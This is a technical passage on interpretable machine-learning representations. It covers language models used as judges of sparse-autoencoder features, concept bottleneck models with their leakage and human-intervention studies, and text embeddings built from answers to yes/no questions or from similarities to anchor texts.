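Of the three, concept scores are the closest to readable dimensions, but they worked only when someone already suspected the right cue. A person has to choose the concept and collect examples of it, so a hospital tag that nobody thinks of gets no score. Likewise, reading a list of named dimensions won't reveal a false cue that the list leaves out.

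### Language models as judges

Tests on people are slow, and a sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of entries for a single layer, so researchers often use language models as judges. Typically, one model reads passages in which an entry is active and writes a short description of the entry, and another uses the description to predict whether the entry will be active in new passages. In some tests, the second model also predicts the exact word on which the entry is active, or how strongly it is active. A poor result can mean that the entry has no clear meaning or only that the description was bad. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, acknowledge that their tool for browsing entries depends heavily on such descriptions.

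A language model can also take the intrusion test directly, without a description. Paulo and Belrose judged 56 entries themselves, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with those of Claude Sonnet 3.5. On a set of 40 entries, the two human judges' scores had a correlation of 0.87 with each other, and Claude's scores had correlations of 0.86 with one judge's and 0.69 with the other's. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model they tried, found only 27% of the intruders. People mostly scored the entries higher than Claude did, which suggests that Claude wasn't relying on patterns too obscure for a person to see.

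Agreement between a model and human readers can look high or low depending on the measure. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a new way to train sparse autoencoders, compared GPT-5-mini with three people recruited at a university. Each person made 450 predictions about whether entries would be active, covering 30 entries in all. The model's predictions matched theirs 97.3% of the time, but its scores for the entries correlated with theirs at only 0.74, which leaves almost half the variation in the human scores unexplained. Predictions can easily agree when most cases are obvious. The correlation is more useful to someone choosing between entries, because that choice depends on the scores.

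Agreement on English text may not carry over to other data. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used a language model as the judge for Boltz-1, which predicts the structure of proteins. Each trial gave the judge four stretches of protein in which an entry was active and one intruder. The judge was right in 34.3% of trials, well above the 20% expected from guessing, but about three points of this came from a cue in how the researchers had marked the sequences. In trials without the cue, a simple rule based on which amino acids appeared was right 37.1% of the time, more often than the judge. The judge's accuracy also rose from 28% when the intruder came first in the list to 40% when it came last. The order was random, so this bias adds noise without favouring particular entries. A score above chance can therefore come from the layout of the test or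 from a pattern much simpler than the one a description would name.

Even a language model whose judgments agreed perfectly with people's would show only what a dimension responds to. Suppose people and a language model both label one of the robot's dimensions "laptop nearby". To correct the robot, its owner also needs to know whether to raise or lower the value, by how much, whether the path depends on it, and what else will change. The comparisons between people and language models didn't measure any of this, and their human judges weren't users trying to get something done. The odd-one-out task also leaves out the difficulty that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found, because the language model is given only five passages at a time and told to find the one that doesn't belong. It doesn't have to detect that something is wrong or work out roughly where to look.

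## Concept bottlenecks: dimensions named before training

A designer can choose what each dimension will mean before training, so nobody has to work it out afterwards. In a concept bottleneck model, the designer lists features, called concepts, and trains a network to output one number for each. A second model then makes the prediction from those numbers alone. Koh and co-authors introduced the design in 2020. Its main attraction is that a user can intervene by overwriting a wrong concept value, and the software then recomputes the prediction.

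### Two models in a row

The first network, $g$, turns an input $x$ into a number between 0 and 1 for each concept, such as 0.9 for "a laptop is in the way". The second model, $f$, turns these numbers into a prediction, so the whole system outputs $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. In most versions, $f$ is based on a weighted sum, and a person can read its weights. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested one such version on users.

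Training requires examples that come with the correct value of every concept as well as the correct label. Koh and co-authors described three ways to use them:

- In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the concepts, and $f$ separately learns to predict the label from the correct concept values.
- In sequential training, the designer trains $g$ first and then trains $f$ on the outputs of $g$, mistakes included.
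- In joint training, the designer adjusts both models at once to minimise a combined loss.

The combined loss is

$$\sum_i \Bigl[\, L_Y\bigl(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\bigr) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\bigl(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\bigr) \Bigr],$$

where $y_i$ is the correct label of example $i$ and $c_{ij}$ is the correct value of its concept $j$. $L_Y$ penalises wrong labels, $L_C$ penalises wrong concept values, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts count. If $\lambda$ is zero, the network can use the concept dimensions for anything that helps with the label, and their names mean nothing.

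### One intervention in numbers

Suppose the coffee robot has a safety system with three concepts: a laptop is in the way, the mug is tilting, and a hand is nearby. The second model computes the score

$$s = 4 \times \text{laptop} + 3 \times \text{tilt} + 5 \times \text{hand} - 2$$

and converts it to a probability of stopping, $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The robot stops if the probability is above 50%.

On a badly lit desk, $g$ misses a closed black laptop and outputs 0.10 for the laptop, 0.05 for tilt and 0.05 for a hand. The score is 0.40 + 0.15 + 0.25 − 2 = −1.20, which gives a 23% probability of stopping, so the robot carries on. The owner sees the 0.10 next to "laptop" and changes it to 1. The score becomes 4 + 0.15 + 0.25 − 2 = 2.40, the probability rises to 92%, and the robot stops.

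The display showed her that the robot had failed to detect the laptop, so she has diagnosed the fault as well as corrected the output. But the intervention does not change $g$, so the robot may miss the same laptop tomorrow unless it also learns from her correction.

### Leakage

A concept's name doesn't prevent the network from storing other information in its value. Researchers call this leakage. Soft concepts are especially prone to it because their values can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, which leaves room for much more information than a yes or a no.

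Suppose the designer of the safety system forgot about hands and listed only the laptop, and that the score is now $10 \times \text{laptop} - 2.5$. Joint training could produce a network with these outputs:

| Scene | Laptop value | Score | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop in the way | 0.9 | 6.5 | Stops |
| Nothing in the way | 0.1 | −1.5 | Carries on |
| Hand nearby, no laptop | 0.4 | 1.5 | Stops |

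Anyone who counts values below 0.5 as "no laptop" will conclude that the concept is perfectly accurate, although it also carries a signal about hands. Training on the combined loss encourages this leak. With the usual logarithmic losses, raising the value from 0.1 to 0.4 in the scene with the hand adds 0.41 to the concept loss but lowers the label loss by 1.50. The leak therefore reduces the total loss in that scene whenever $\lambda$ is below about 3.7.

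Suppose the owner notices the 0.4, sees that there is no laptop, and corrects the value to 0. The score drops to −2.5 and the robot moves towards the hand, so her accurate correction makes the robot's decision worse.

A long list of concepts can leak even more, according to Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*. An ordinary classifier computes its class scores as $W\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the embedding and $W$ a table of weights. A concept layer multiplies the embedding by another table, $W_C$, and the final layer multiplies the result by $W_F$. If the list is long enough, there is a $W_F$ for which

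$$W_F W_C\, \phi(x) \approx W\phi(x),$$

even if $W_C$ consists of random numbers. The predictions would then be about as good as before, but the concept names would be labels on random mixtures of features. To limit this, Shi and colleagues let only the five concepts that contribute most count towards each class score.

Another remedy is to use hard concepts, rounding every value to 0 or 1 before $f$ receives it. Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, cite earlier work in which independent training with hard concepts resisted leakage much better but greatly reduced accuracy. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, compared models on CUB, a collection of bird photographs that researchers use to test these models. A jointly trained model with soft concepts identified 70.8% of the birds, an independently trained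 model with hard concepts identified 64.4%, and a network without a bottleneck identified 91.9%. Hard concepts can leak too, since a network can still use a pattern of zeros and ones as a code.

The Oracle Impurity Score measures how much information the value of one concept carries about another, beyond what their real correlation explains. The Niche Impurity Score measures such information when it is spread over several dimensions. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) used a more direct test in *Measuring What Matters*. They rounded a model's own concept values to 0 or 1 and gave them back to the model as if they were corrections. Rounding leaves the yes-or-no answer for each concept unchanged, so any loss of accuracy must come from removing information held in the decimals.

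Galliamov and colleagues try to prevent leakage by changing what training rewards. They use mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Their models maximise

$$I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) - \beta\, I(X;C),$$

where $X$ is the input, $Z$ an embedding computed from it, $C$ the concept values and $Y$ the label. The first two terms keep the concepts tied to the embedding and useful for predicting the label. The third puts a price, $\beta$, on everything that the concept values reveal about the input. Mutual information is hard to compute exactly, so they offer two approximations, both of which work with existing designs and need no extra labels.

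On CUB, the better approximation raised the accuracy of the jointly trained soft model from 70.8% to 72.7%. On aPY, a set of object photographs, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 86.0%, close to the 86.6% of an unrestricted network. Results on animal photographs were mixed, and some models became slightly less accurate. Galliamov and colleagues also report less leakage and more reliable interventions. But the objective still permits leakage. In the example with the hand, the leaked signal helps to predict the label, so the second term rewards it while the third penalises it. The outcome depends on $\beta$.

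### Missing concepts and the price of labels

No intervention can supply a concept that the designer left out. To measure the damage, Skirzyński and colleagues generated drawings of fictional robots of two types, Glorps and Drents, which differ in their body parts. They wrote the rule that determines the type, so they knew exactly which concepts mattered. An ordinary network identified the type correctly 88% of the time. The standard concept bottleneck gave very different results depending on where its concepts came from:

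| Source of the concepts | Before correction | After correcting all uncertain concepts |
|---|---|---|
| The true rule | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| A list that people might write from a sample | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, labelled by software | 71.9% | 53.6% |
| A language model | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| Single words ranked by software | 74.2% | 68.4% |

The corrections in this table were always accurate. They made the bottleneck model more accurate than the ordinary network when the concepts came from the true rule, but not when the concept list came from a sample. That list named six specific foot shapes, while the rule depended on whether feet were pointy or flat. In the test set, 40% of the robots had feet of some other shape, so every foot concept was correctly marked false and the model couldn't tell whether the feet were pointy. Even with every concept corrected, it classified only 77% of these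 robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest.

Some designs also pass along image information that the list of concepts doesn't cover, which might make up for a missing concept. With the incomplete list, none of the three designs that Skirzyński and colleagues tried beat the ordinary network, even when given the true concept values. One of them, the concept embedding model, represents each concept by a learned vector. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could recover the missing distinction from these vectors 99% of the time, but a probe trained on familiar feet was right only 30% to 90% of the time. The vectors therefore contained the distinction, but not in a form that a model trained on familiar robots could reliably use.

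A designer could try to avoid omissions by listing more concepts, but people then have to label every example for each added concept. CUB has 312 attributes and 11,788 photographs, which makes almost 3.7 million values. Few datasets have such labels, and 72 of the 123 papers on concept bottlenecks that Skirzyński and colleagues surveyed used CUB.

Even these labels can be wrong for a particular photograph. Bogani and colleagues point out that CUB's concept labels apply to whole species, so a bird photographed from behind may have the label "striped breast" although its breast isn't visible. A network trained on that photograph has to predict the label from something else, such as the bird's shape, so the concept no longer means what its name suggests.

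### Concepts from language models

Many designers now use a language model to write the list of concepts and a vision-language model to label the images. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Shi and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to list the most important features of each class, the things usually seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They removed near-duplicates and concepts too similar to class names, which left 4,751. They then used OWLv2, an object detector, to label which concepts appeared in each training image.

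This saves a lot of labour, but the resulting lists are somewhat arbitrary. When Shi and colleagues generated the concepts for a smaller dataset five times, pairs of lists overlapped by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, even after they matched phrases with similar meanings. The detector was also poor at recognising actions and relations. In a test with 236 pairs of phrases, such as a dog jumping to catch a frisbee and a dog resting beside one, it accepted the false phrase 97% of the time, compared with 19% for GPT-4o.

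When software had labelled the fictional robots' concepts, correcting them with true values reduced the standard model's accuracy to barely better than a coin toss. The rounding test reduced accuracy by a similar amount, so Skirzyński and colleagues attribute the loss to leakage. They found the same drop on two real datasets. Users of such a model would get more accurate predictions if they left its concept mistakes uncorrected.

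Cagliyan and colleagues replace the list of numbers with text. A vision-language model describes each image in several captions, software deletes class names and broader category names from them, and a separate text classifier predicts the class from what remains. The classifier never receives the image, and its errors cannot change how the vision-language model writes captions. Cagliyan and colleagues call this design leakage-free by construction. Using text does stop class information from leaking through decimals, but a caption's wording could still hint at the class in ways that a reader wouldn't notice. After training, they find the phrases whose removal most reduces the score of the correct class and group them into a list of concepts for each class. The designer therefore doesn't have to list concepts in advance, but they are named only after training.

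Designers have also built language models with concept layers, such as CB-LLM (Sun and others, 2025). It avoids manual labelling by using the similarity between a text's embedding and the embedding of each concept's name as that concept's value. Sun and others note that a negative value could mean either that the text denies the concept or only that it doesn't mention it. Shi and colleagues use the same scoring for the text side of their model and set negative values to zero to avoid this ambiguity.

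A simpler version leaves the language model unchanged. In what Skirzyński and colleagues call a typed decision model, a developer writes fixed questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers. These questions are the concepts. A language model answers them, and a rule turns the answers into a decision, such as whether a software agent may take its next action. Anyone who can read the questions can check the answers, but the decision still depends on whether the developer asked the right questions.

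### Corrections made by software

Most evidence that interventions work comes from tests without users. Koh and co-authors, for example, replaced wrong concept values with the correct ones from the dataset and found that predictions improved. Such tests show what a user could achieve if they knew every correct value and were willing to enter as many as needed.

Two papers from 2026 report large gains from other automatic corrections. Shi and colleagues raised the value of each concept that the labels marked as present in an image by a fixed amount. Accuracy on ImageNet increased from 81.74% to 87.06%. This corrected 41% of the wrong predictions and made fewer than 3% of the right ones wrong. When they shuffled the concept labels, accuracy was 81.08%, slightly below the original, so the gain depended on raising the right concepts.

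The size of the correction also mattered. When Shi and colleagues replaced all the values with the labels, 1 for present and 0 for absent, accuracy dropped to 49.41%. They explain that this discards the strength of each concept and treats everything the detector missed as absent. They got their better result by raising values by half of a large typical activation. Raising them by four times as much reduced accuracy to 77.26%. A user who knows that a concept is present would not know which number to enter, so the software would have to choose it.

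The labels may also have revealed information about the correct class. For training images, Shi and colleagues asked the detector only about concepts from the list for the image's true class. If they labelled the test images in the same way, the correction could raise only concepts associated with that class. In a separate test, they switched off every concept outside the list used for each image, which alone raised accuracy from 81.91% to 86.46%.

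They also debugged the model by hand, though they had built it themselves. The model confused barber chairs with barbershops because it linked the concept "a customer" more strongly to barbershops. They traced this to the language model that had produced the text labels. It had rated "a customer" as closer in meaning to "barbershop" than to "barber chair". Making the two links equally strong corrected five predictions in a sample of 100 and introduced two new errors.

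Cagliyan and colleagues took the 20 classes with the most errors in each dataset and added a phrase to the caption of every test image in those classes. The phrase was the top-ranked concept for the image's true class. Accuracy rose from 60.6% to 72.8% on flowers, from 62.3% to 75.2% on the small photographs of CIFAR-100, and from 41.7% to 55.5% on CUB. But they used the true class to choose the phrase, and the classifier already relied on that phrase for that class. The test therefore shows that the classifier responds to its concepts, but not that a person who is unsure of the class could find a helpful phrase.

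Skirzyński and colleagues made their simulation more realistic with an expert who is right about each concept 80% of the time. When the concepts came from the true rule, letting this expert correct at most one concept per robot raised the standard model's accuracy from 84.5% to 88.6%. Letting the expert correct all uncertain concepts raised it only to 86.0%, probably because the expert also overwrote correct values.

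The simulated expert and a language model were each right about 80% of the time, but the language model's corrections were much less useful. Averaged over different numbers of corrections, the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, and the language model's achieved 11%. Average accuracy didn't show that the language model's errors were concentrated on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

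Knees also show how a sensible design choice can remove most of the benefit of interventions. The network could only guess whether a robot had knees, and both types of robot can have them, so a designer might forbid the model from counting knees as evidence against a type. In the experiment, this rule reduced the weight on knees to zero, and accuracy before any correction went up because the model no longer relied on a guess. But correcting every concept then added only one or two points, compared with about eight without the rule, a loss that a designer would miss by checking only the uncorrected accuracy.

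Corrections also take time. In another simulation by Skirzyński and colleagues, models classified completed Sudoku boards as valid or invalid, with one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. They had to be right on 99% of the boards they classified and could leave the rest to a person. On clear images, the standard bottleneck classified 80% of the boards by itself, and an ordinary network only 3%. The bottleneck's share rose to 84% when a person checked up to three concepts on each remaining board, and to 88.5% when the person checked all 27. But after subtracting the human work, the saving was smaller with 27 checks than with three, though the results varied a lot between training runs.

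### Corrections made by people

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, tested concept bottlenecks with 12 people who had expertise in dermatology and 104 lay people. Each dermatology participant decided whether each of ten photographs showed a malignant melanoma or a benign seborrhoeic keratosis. They saw the model's diagnosis, which was right for 70% of the photographs, and its values for 22 concepts such as "plaque" and "scale". They could change each value with a slider, and one of the two groups also had heat maps.

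Seven of the 12 participants used the sliders. They made 93 changes, only 14 of which changed the model's diagnosis. The people who made changes diagnosed 78.6% of the photographs correctly, and those who didn't diagnosed 78.0% correctly. With so few participants, this comparison could detect only a very large effect. The study also had no group that worked without the model or saw only its diagnosis, so it doesn't show whether the concepts helped.

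Participants' changes often made the concept values more accurate without making the model's diagnosis more accurate. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model relied on different concepts from the ones people would use. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time on photographs where they left the sliders alone, but with its original diagnosis only 66% of the time where they used them. Furby and colleagues take this as a sign that interventions reduce excessive trust. It could equally mean that people used the sliders when they already disagreed with the model.

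The lay participants played Blackjack with advice from a model that recognised the cards. Furby and colleagues assigned them to eight groups of 13, half with an accurate model and half with a less accurate one. The groups differed in whether they saw only the recommended move, also saw the concepts, could change the concepts, or had heat maps as well. Participants' choice of the best move, leaving out the groups with heat maps, was as follows:

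| Advice | Accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Could change concepts but did not | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Changed concepts | 83.8% | 84.3% |

Seeing the concepts helped in both cases, and the overall difference was barely statistically significant. Changing them seemed to help only with the less accurate model, with no significant benefit overall. Of the 52 people who could change concepts, 23 did so, so the bottom row covers very few people. Bogani and colleagues add that the sliders may have confused people, because a question such as whether the dealer's card is worth ten can only be answered yes or no.

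Bogani and colleagues ran two larger studies with crowd workers, 363 of whom judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent and 342 of whom told two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items. Those in the first of four groups worked alone, and the others saw the model's label, the label with six concepts, or the label with six concepts that they could switch on and off. The researchers chose the items so that the model was right about eight of them and wrong about two. Participants received no feedback on their answers. They were right this often:

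| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |

In both studies, the groups that saw concepts did significantly better than participants who worked alone, but not significantly better overall than the group that saw only the label. A participant who always copied the model would have scored 80%, so even the best groups improved on the model by only about three points.

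The concepts did help some people resist the model's mistakes. When the model misjudged an email, participants who could see its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label. In the apartment study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, by contrast, people who saw the model's weights were worse at correcting its mistake. One possible reason is that people can check a concept value against the email itself, whereas a weight describes the model in general.

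About a third of the people who could change concepts never did (31 of 87 in the email study and 30 of 86 in the sparrow study). Leaving them out made no difference for emails. For sparrows, it raised the group's accuracy from 83% to 86%, which was significantly better than the label-only group, but only just. This comparison is no longer randomized, and the people who chose to use the controls may have been more careful to begin with. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, since leaving out people who never used the controls had no such effect in the email study. That is a fair point, but care may matter more with sparrows, where a participant can find the right answer by looking closely.

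Participants were more likely to change wrong values than correct ones. For sparrows, they changed 33% of the wrong values and 5% of the correct ones, and for emails 22% and 9%. But correct values are usually more common. In an email with one wrong concept and five correct ones, these rates imply an average of 0.22 changes to the wrong concept and 0.45 to the correct ones, so most changes would introduce an error. For a sparrow, the averages would be 0.33 and 0.25. Some participants may only have been trying things out, but it makes sense that they did better on sparrows, because a striped chest is visible and an email's "operational tone" is a matter of opinion. The sparrow study was also easier than real use, since Bogani and colleagues picked photographs that clearly showed all six features and checked the labels themselves.

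## Text embeddings made of answers to questions

A search engine compares texts by their embeddings and doesn't have to predict a label. Its designer can still decide in advance what each dimension means, by writing a list of yes/no questions and giving each one its own dimension. A text's value in a dimension is 1 if the answer to that question is yes and 0 if it is no. A language model can answer the questions, so nobody has to do it by hand for each text.

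### Two texts and four questions

Suppose an archive contains these two texts:

- Text A: "The bakery closed on Monday because its oven had broken down."
- Text B: "My oven won't heat up. Should I repair it or buy a new one?"

| Question | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| Is it about a kitchen appliance? | 1 | 1 |
| Does it mention a fault? | 1 | 1 |
| Does it mention a business? | 1 | 0 |
| Does it ask for advice? | 0 | 1 |

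The embeddings are $a = (1,1,1,0)$ and $b = (1,1,0,1)$. Their cosine, the usual measure of similarity, is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert} = \frac{1+1+0+0}{\sqrt3\,\sqrt3} = \frac23.$$

The numerator is the number of questions answered yes for both texts. Here those are the questions about appliances and faults, and each adds one third to the similarity. The questions about businesses and advice are each answered yes for only one text, which makes that text's vector longer and so lowers the similarity. Without these two questions, the similarity would be 1. The similarity of two ordinary embeddings can be broken down in the same way, but into hundreds of products that have no names.

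### Asking a language model every question

*Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions* (Benara, Singh and colleagues, 2024) introduced this design as QA-Emb. GPT-4 writes questions that suit the task, and smaller language models answer them for each text. The designer has to choose a good list of questions but doesn't train the language model.

They tested it on brain scans of three people who had each listened to more than 20 hours of podcast stories. The scans measured activity in about 100,000 small regions of each brain. At each word, the software embedded the preceding ten words and predicted the activity in each region from a weighted sum of the answers. With up to 674 questions, the average correlation between predicted and measured activity was 0.116. This was 26% higher than with Eng1000, an older readable embedding made of 985 word statistics, and 5% higher than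 with the ordinary embedding BERT, but 7% lower than with the best embedding from the LLaMA language models.

The list of questions can be much shorter, so that a person can read it in a few minutes. For one participant, 29 questions gave a correlation of 0.122, compared with 0.118 for all of Eng1000 and about 0.14 for the larger set of questions. The weights could also be checked against existing neuroscience, which few readable embeddings allow. For a question about whether the sentence describes a physical setting, the weights highlighted brain areas that neuroscientists associate with places.

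QA-Emb did less well at search. Benara and colleagues used answers to 2,000 questions to find the right documents among 5,210, and scored each search by the rank of the first right document, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on. The average score was 0.45. BM25, a standard formula based on the words that a query and a document share, scored 0.77, and combining the two methods raised the score only to 0.80. A few general questions may be enough for stories heard ten words at a time, but a search has to distinguish between documents on nearly the same subject.

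### Questions that separate similar texts

Questions such as "Is it about health?" have the same answer for too many texts. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Framework for Producing Interpretable Semantic Text Embeddings*, look for more selective ones by contrasting groups of texts. Their method, CQG-MBQA, generates questions as follows:

1. AnglE, an ordinary embedding model, turns 6.8 million texts into vectors, and a clustering algorithm sorts these into 5,000 groups.
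2. For each group, GPT-4o-mini receives six texts from the group, 18 from the nearest groups and 18 from elsewhere. It writes ten questions that should have the answer yes for the first six texts and no for the rest.
3. It then answers each question for ten sample texts, half of them from the group. The question's score is the share of yes answers inside the group minus the share outside.
4. The software keeps at most four questions per group, preferring high scores, and removes questions that are too similar in meaning to others.

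Suppose a group of texts is about whales and dolphins. A question about living in water would also fit texts about sharks, and a question about mammals would also fit texts about deer. Among these animals, only whales and dolphins would fit a question about hunting by echolocation.

This process left 9,614 questions, and asking a language model all of them about every text would be too expensive. Sun and colleagues estimate that GPT-4o-mini would cost \$244,551 to answer 10,000 questions about each of the 8.8 million passages in MS MARCO, a collection for testing search engines. Instead, they collect GPT-4o-mini's answers for about 1,000 texts per question and train a small classifier for each question to predict those answers. The classifiers use AnglE's vector for the text, so AnglE has to run only once per text, and the estimated cost falls to \$41.

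The questions depend on which contrasts the language model happens to be given. *QIME* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such methods overlook specialist knowledge. For medical texts, it bases the questions on an ontology, a structured catalogue of a field's concepts. These questions should suit a doctor better than ones drawn from contrasts between arbitrary groups of texts, if the ontology contains the distinctions the doctor needs.

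### Anchor texts instead of questions

An embedding of zeros and ones needs many dimensions because each one records only a yes or no. *LDIR* (Wang, Shen and Huang, 2025) replaces the questions with 200 or 500 anchor texts from the same collection of 6.8 million texts. Each dimension is the cosine similarity between the new text and one anchor. To cover a wide range of subjects, the software repeatedly adds a text that is far from the anchors it has already chosen.

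An ordinary model such as AnglE supplies the vectors for these comparisons. If $\hat e(t)$ is its vector for the text $t$ and $\hat a_j$ its vector for anchor $j$, both scaled to length 1, the new embedding is

$$s_j = \hat a_j \cdot \hat e(t), \qquad j = 1, \dots, n.$$

Each value in an LDIR embedding is a weighted sum of AnglE's dimensions, so LDIR is a linear map of an opaque embedding. It attaches a readable text to every axis but adds no information about the text being embedded.

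Wang and colleagues illustrate this with four anchors and the titles of two papers:

| Subject of the anchor | Title about finding names in text | Title about a patch antenna |
|---|---|---|
| Finding names and relations in text | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Predicting emotions from tutoring dialogue | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| A slot antenna for wireless links | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| An antenna design with slot antennas | 0.36 | 0.66 |

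A reader can tell which title is about antennas. The reader also has far fewer dimensions to inspect than with CQG-MBQA. Their values are graded, so a text can be close to one anchor and somewhat close to another.

But the values are harder to check. Nobody can work out by reading that a similarity should be 0.53, the way anyone can read a text and decide whether it mentions a fault. That value might reflect a shared interest in language, a shared use of computers or the style of academic titles. A value of 0.38 also doesn't mean that the first title has anything to do with antennas, since unrelated texts evidently don't score zero.

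Wang and colleagues accept that LDIR gives up some interpretability. They tried to recover it by computing four similarities to each anchor, using models trained on grammar, meaning, sentiment and logical inference. This version averaged 61.4 out of 100 on three tests of text similarity, compared with 74.4 for CQG-MBQA. They could say more about how two texts were alike, but lost much of the accuracy that was the reason for using anchors.

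### A hierarchy of questions

In *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions*, Oda, Chuang and colleagues (2026) return to questions and try to reduce how many a person has to read. They sort the same collection of texts into 40 broad groups, split each group into five, and repeat the split twice, which gives four levels. At each level, they generate questions with the contrast method of Sun and colleagues. The questions become more specific from level to level, with 861 at the second, 3,462 at the third and 13,914 at the fourth.

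The software then links each specific question to a more general one. It turns both into statements and uses a second model to estimate how likely the specific statement is to imply the general one. For instance, "The text is about treating asthma" implies "The text is about health". The software picks whichever question from the broader group has the highest probability.

The embedding still contains the answers to the specific questions, and the software still uses them to compare texts. Only the explanation changes. If ten specific questions all link to the same general question, and the answer to each is yes for both texts, the reader sees the general question instead of the ten specific ones.

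One example from Oda and colleagues compares a search query about what level of blood pressure is too low with a passage that answers it. Four of the specific questions with a yes for both texts shrink to two general ones:

| Specific question is about | General question is about |
|---|---|
| Use in academic settings or coursework | Enhancing understanding or skills |
| Intent to explain a concept or process | Enhancing understanding or skills |
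| A clinical or educational context | Physical or anatomical concepts |
| Health or medical conditions | Physical or anatomical concepts |

The general questions are shorter to read, but they don't always replace the specific ones accurately. For example, a text can have an educational context without discussing anatomy. Across many pairs of levels, the second model rated more than 67% of the specific questions as implying their general ones. When a specific question doesn't imply its general one, the reader sees a reason for the similarity that wasn't used to compute it.

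Some of the answers are also doubtful, because a short search query seems neither suitable for coursework nor intended to explain something.

Oda and colleagues also cite two 2026 methods that work without questions. iBERT splits embeddings into senses, and Shin and Kim use sparse autoencoders to match sentence embeddings with human concepts. Oda and colleagues argue that dense values, as in LDIR, let people interpret the same vector differently, and that yes/no answers reduce this ambiguity. This is plausible, but they don't compare readers' interpretations.

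### Accuracy and the number of questions to read

The table shows average scores out of 100 on three kinds of task. The similarity score measures how closely the embedding's ranking of sentence pairs matches people's ratings. The search score is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the results, and the grouping score is higher when clusters match the texts' known categories. Wang and colleagues report the scores for LDIR, and Oda and colleagues report those for the hierarchy.

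| Embedding | Dimensions | Similarity | Search | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnglE (ordinary) | 1,024 | 85.9 | 56.2 | 42.1 |
| OpenAI's ada-002 (ordinary) | 1,536 | 82.3 | 58.0 | 43.1 |
| Word counts | 28,996 | 56.2 | 24.0 | 10.6 |
| Questions generated as in QA-Emb | 10,654 | 65.2 | 17.2 | 29.0 |
| CQG-MBQA | 9,614 | 77.6 | 30.0 | 35.5 |
| LDIR with AnglE | 500 | 82.8 | 46.7 | 38.7 |
| Hierarchy, fourth level | 13,914 | 79.3 | 31.6 | 38.0 |
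| Hierarchy, third level | 3,462 | 78.8 | 27.3 | 36.9 |
| Hierarchy, second level | 861 | 74.3 | 16.7 | 32.6 |

For the QA-Emb row, Sun and colleagues reconstructed the method by combining questions generated in its style with their own lightweight classifiers. The row is a fair test of how much contrasting groups with each other improves the questions, but not of the original method, which chooses questions for one task and has a language model answer them.

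CQG-MBQA, LDIR with AnglE and the hierarchy all start from AnglE's vectors, so comparing them with the first row shows roughly how much performance they lose by being readable. CQG-MBQA loses 8 points on similarity and almost half of the search score. BM25, a formula that counts shared words and is also easy to read, scores 43.2 on the same search tests, higher than every set of questions in the table.

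Sun and colleagues measure the reader's effort, which they call cognitive load, by counting the questions answered yes for both texts. The count averages 449 for CQG-MBQA and 1,467 for questions generated by QA-Emb's method. At five seconds per question, reading the 449 questions for one pair of texts would take about 37 minutes.

There are several ways to shorten the list, each with a drawback. Wang and colleagues estimate that CQG-MBQA with about 1,000 of its questions has a load of 43 and a similarity score of 75.2. For LDIR, they set the 25 highest values of each text to 1 and the rest to 0, which gives a load of 14 with 500 anchors but lowers the similarity score from 82.8 to 75.9.

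Reading the hierarchy's general questions in place of specific ones shortens the list without changing the task score. This helps most at the deeper levels, where the list is longest. Oda and colleagues consider the third level the best balance because the fourth adds many questions to read and little accuracy. In the table, this holds for similarity, where the third level scores only half a point below the fourth, but less so for search, where it scores more than four points below.

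They also tested whether general questions work better because they are general or only because there are fewer of them, by comparing each higher level with a random sample of the same number of specific questions. When the classifiers needed a probability above 70% to answer yes, the general questions gave better similarity scores, especially when there were few questions. At that threshold, the answer to most specific questions was no, which revealed little about a text. When a probability above 30% was enough, the general and specific questions scored almost the same.

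Shared answers only partly explain how similar two texts are. The similarity of the two texts about ovens also depended on the questions about businesses and advice, each of which was answered yes for only one text. A reader who wants to know why two texts are less similar than expected has to check such questions too.

### Whether the answers are right

A readable question helps only if its answer is correct, and even a capable language model can answer incorrectly. Benara and colleagues tested several models on 54 sets of texts, each with one yes/no question. Average accuracy was fairly high, but it was close to chance on a question about whether a text concerned mathematical research. The texts that should have received a no came from other quantitative fields, and the models answered yes for most of them.

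The classifiers add errors of their own. Sun and colleagues' classifiers matched GPT-4o-mini's answers 96% of the time on new texts, but 88% of GPT-4o-mini's answers were no, so always answering no would have matched 88% of the time. People read the yes answers, and GPT-4o-mini agreed with only 74% of those. If errors on two texts were independent, GPT-4o-mini would agree with both answers for only about 55% of the questions that the classifiers answered yes for both texts.

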